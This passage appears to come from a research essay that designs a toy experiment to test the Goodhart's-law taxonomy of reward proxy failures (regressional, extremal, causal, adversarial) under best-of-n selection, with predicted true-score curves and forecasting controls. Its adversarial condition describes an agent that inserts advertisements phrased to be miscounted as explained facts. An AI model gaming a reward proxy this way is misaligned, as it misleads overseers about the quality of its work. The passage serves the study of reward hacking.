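An experiment could build in each flaw separately. Suppose a model writes ten-sentence answers, and each sentence either states a fact or explains one. The true score, V, is the number of facts that have an explanation, so it equals the smaller of the number of facts and the number of explanations. A program computes V, which serves as the gold reward. In the starting model, each sentence has a 20% chance of stating a fact, which gives an average true score of 2.0 out of a possible 5.

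In the regressional condition, the proxy is V plus random noise that stays fixed for each answer. The noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 in one version and heavy-tailed (Student-t with three degrees of freedom) in another. In the extremal condition, the proxy counts facts but ignores explanations. Among ordinary answers, more facts usually mean a higher true score, but answers with more than five facts have too few explanations.

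In the causal condition, the starting model writes "because" once for every fact it explains, and the proxy counts how often the word appears. Researchers raise the count either by selecting answers or by inserting the word into ordinary answers.

In the adversarial condition, an agent writes half of the answers. It replaces three sentences with advertisements and earns money only when its answer wins. The proxy equals V, except that it counts advertisements with a particular phrasing as explained facts. The agent knows the phrasing in one run but not in the other.

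These assumptions lead to the following average true scores, where n is the number of samples in best-of-n:

| Flaw | Expected true score | Result that would refute the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise | Keeps rising: 4.4 at n = 100, 4.9 at n = 10,000 | Any fall beyond sampling error |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Peaks at about 3.3 near n = 25, falls to 2.2 at n = 10,000 | No fall, or a fall below 2.0 |
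| Omitted explanations | Peaks at about 4.5 near n = 55, falls to 2.4 at n = 10,000 and 1.8 at n = 60,000 | No fall, or a fall that stops at 2.0 |
| Counting "because" | Rises toward 5 with selection, stays at 2.0 with insertion | Equal true scores at the same word count |
| Agent with its own goal | At n = 100, 3.0 if it knows the phrasing and 4.7 if it does not | No difference between the two runs |

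At n = 100, normal noise and omitted explanations both give a true score of 4.4, so a single measurement there could not distinguish them. Heavy-tailed noise and omitted explanations both produce a peak in the true score. Omitted explanations eventually push the average true score below its starting level, which independent noise cannot do. When the agent knows the phrasing, the true score rises and then levels off at 3, which looks harmless unless it is compared with the other run.

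The researchers who built in the flaws could calculate all these numbers, so matching them would check the experiment rather than the taxonomy. Testing the taxonomy would require people who did not know which flaw each proxy had. They would receive 10,000 ordinary answers with both scores, and could edit answers and ask whether any other agent had seen the proxy. Before any optimization, they would choose a category and write down the curve they expected.

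The forecasters would have useful evidence even for the extremal case, because about 64 of the 10,000 answers would state six or more facts, and among those the true score would fall as the number of facts rose. A control group would make forecasts from the same evidence without learning the four categories. If its forecasts were just as accurate, the taxonomy would not have helped.

Both groups could also be tested against the 2022 method. They would see the true scores up to n = 100 and forecast the score at n = 10,000, while a computer would fit the best-of-n formula to the same scores and extrapolate. A category would get credit only if forecasts that used it were more accurate than the extrapolation.

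Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because nobody could calculate its path from the starting model's answers alone. It would also show whether training behaves more like selecting answers or inserting words. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question in formalizing the law.

### What was possible in 2018

Researchers could have run much of this experiment in 2018. The best-of-n conditions do not need a language model, since ten random draws can represent the ten sentences of an answer. The noise simulations in *Catastrophic Goodhart* came out in 2024, but in principle they needed only random numbers and enough samples, as did Garrabrant's truncated-normal example and the Campbell's law model. The labelling study required only people and a list of cases.

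Testing the taxonomy on realistic text required later tools, such as the gold reward model of 2022, the GPT-4o rewrites of 2024 and the trained attackers of 2025. Nobody could have measured a turning point for these later models in 2018, but Manheim and Garrabrant could have specified how to assign cases to categories and what each category ruled out.

### The objection that real effects are mixed

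A critic could reply that separating the effects is artificial. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves observed that the effects often occur together, and there is no direct way to remove the noise from a real reward model while leaving its other flaws in place.

In the ten-sentence example, a perfect proxy would give a true score of 5.0 at n = 10,000. Normal noise alone lowers that score by 0.1 points, and omitted explanations alone lower it by 2.6. A proxy with both flaws would give about 3.2, rather than the 2.3 expected if the losses added up, because the noise weakens the selection for answers with too many facts. Adding a regressional flaw to an extremal one therefore improves the result, and no fixed share of the loss belongs to either category. This is another reason to doubt that α and β measure separate amounts of two effects.

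But the experiment can measure such interactions. Four flaws that are each present or absent give 16 combinations, and researchers could run them all. The objection is also weaker against tests that change only one thing, such as telling an agent how the proxy works, because these tests measure the effect of that change in a mixed system without dividing the total loss among categories.

The objection is strongest for real reward models, because nobody fully knows their flaws. Researchers cannot remove all the noise from such a model, but they can add more. In the example, adding normal noise to the proxy that omits explanations raises the true score at n = 10,000 from 2.4 to 3.2. Adding the same noise to the heavy-tailed proxy leaves the true score at about 2.2, because its rare, enormous errors still determine which answer is selected. The two proxies have similar true scores without the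 added noise, so their different responses to it would help identify the flaw.
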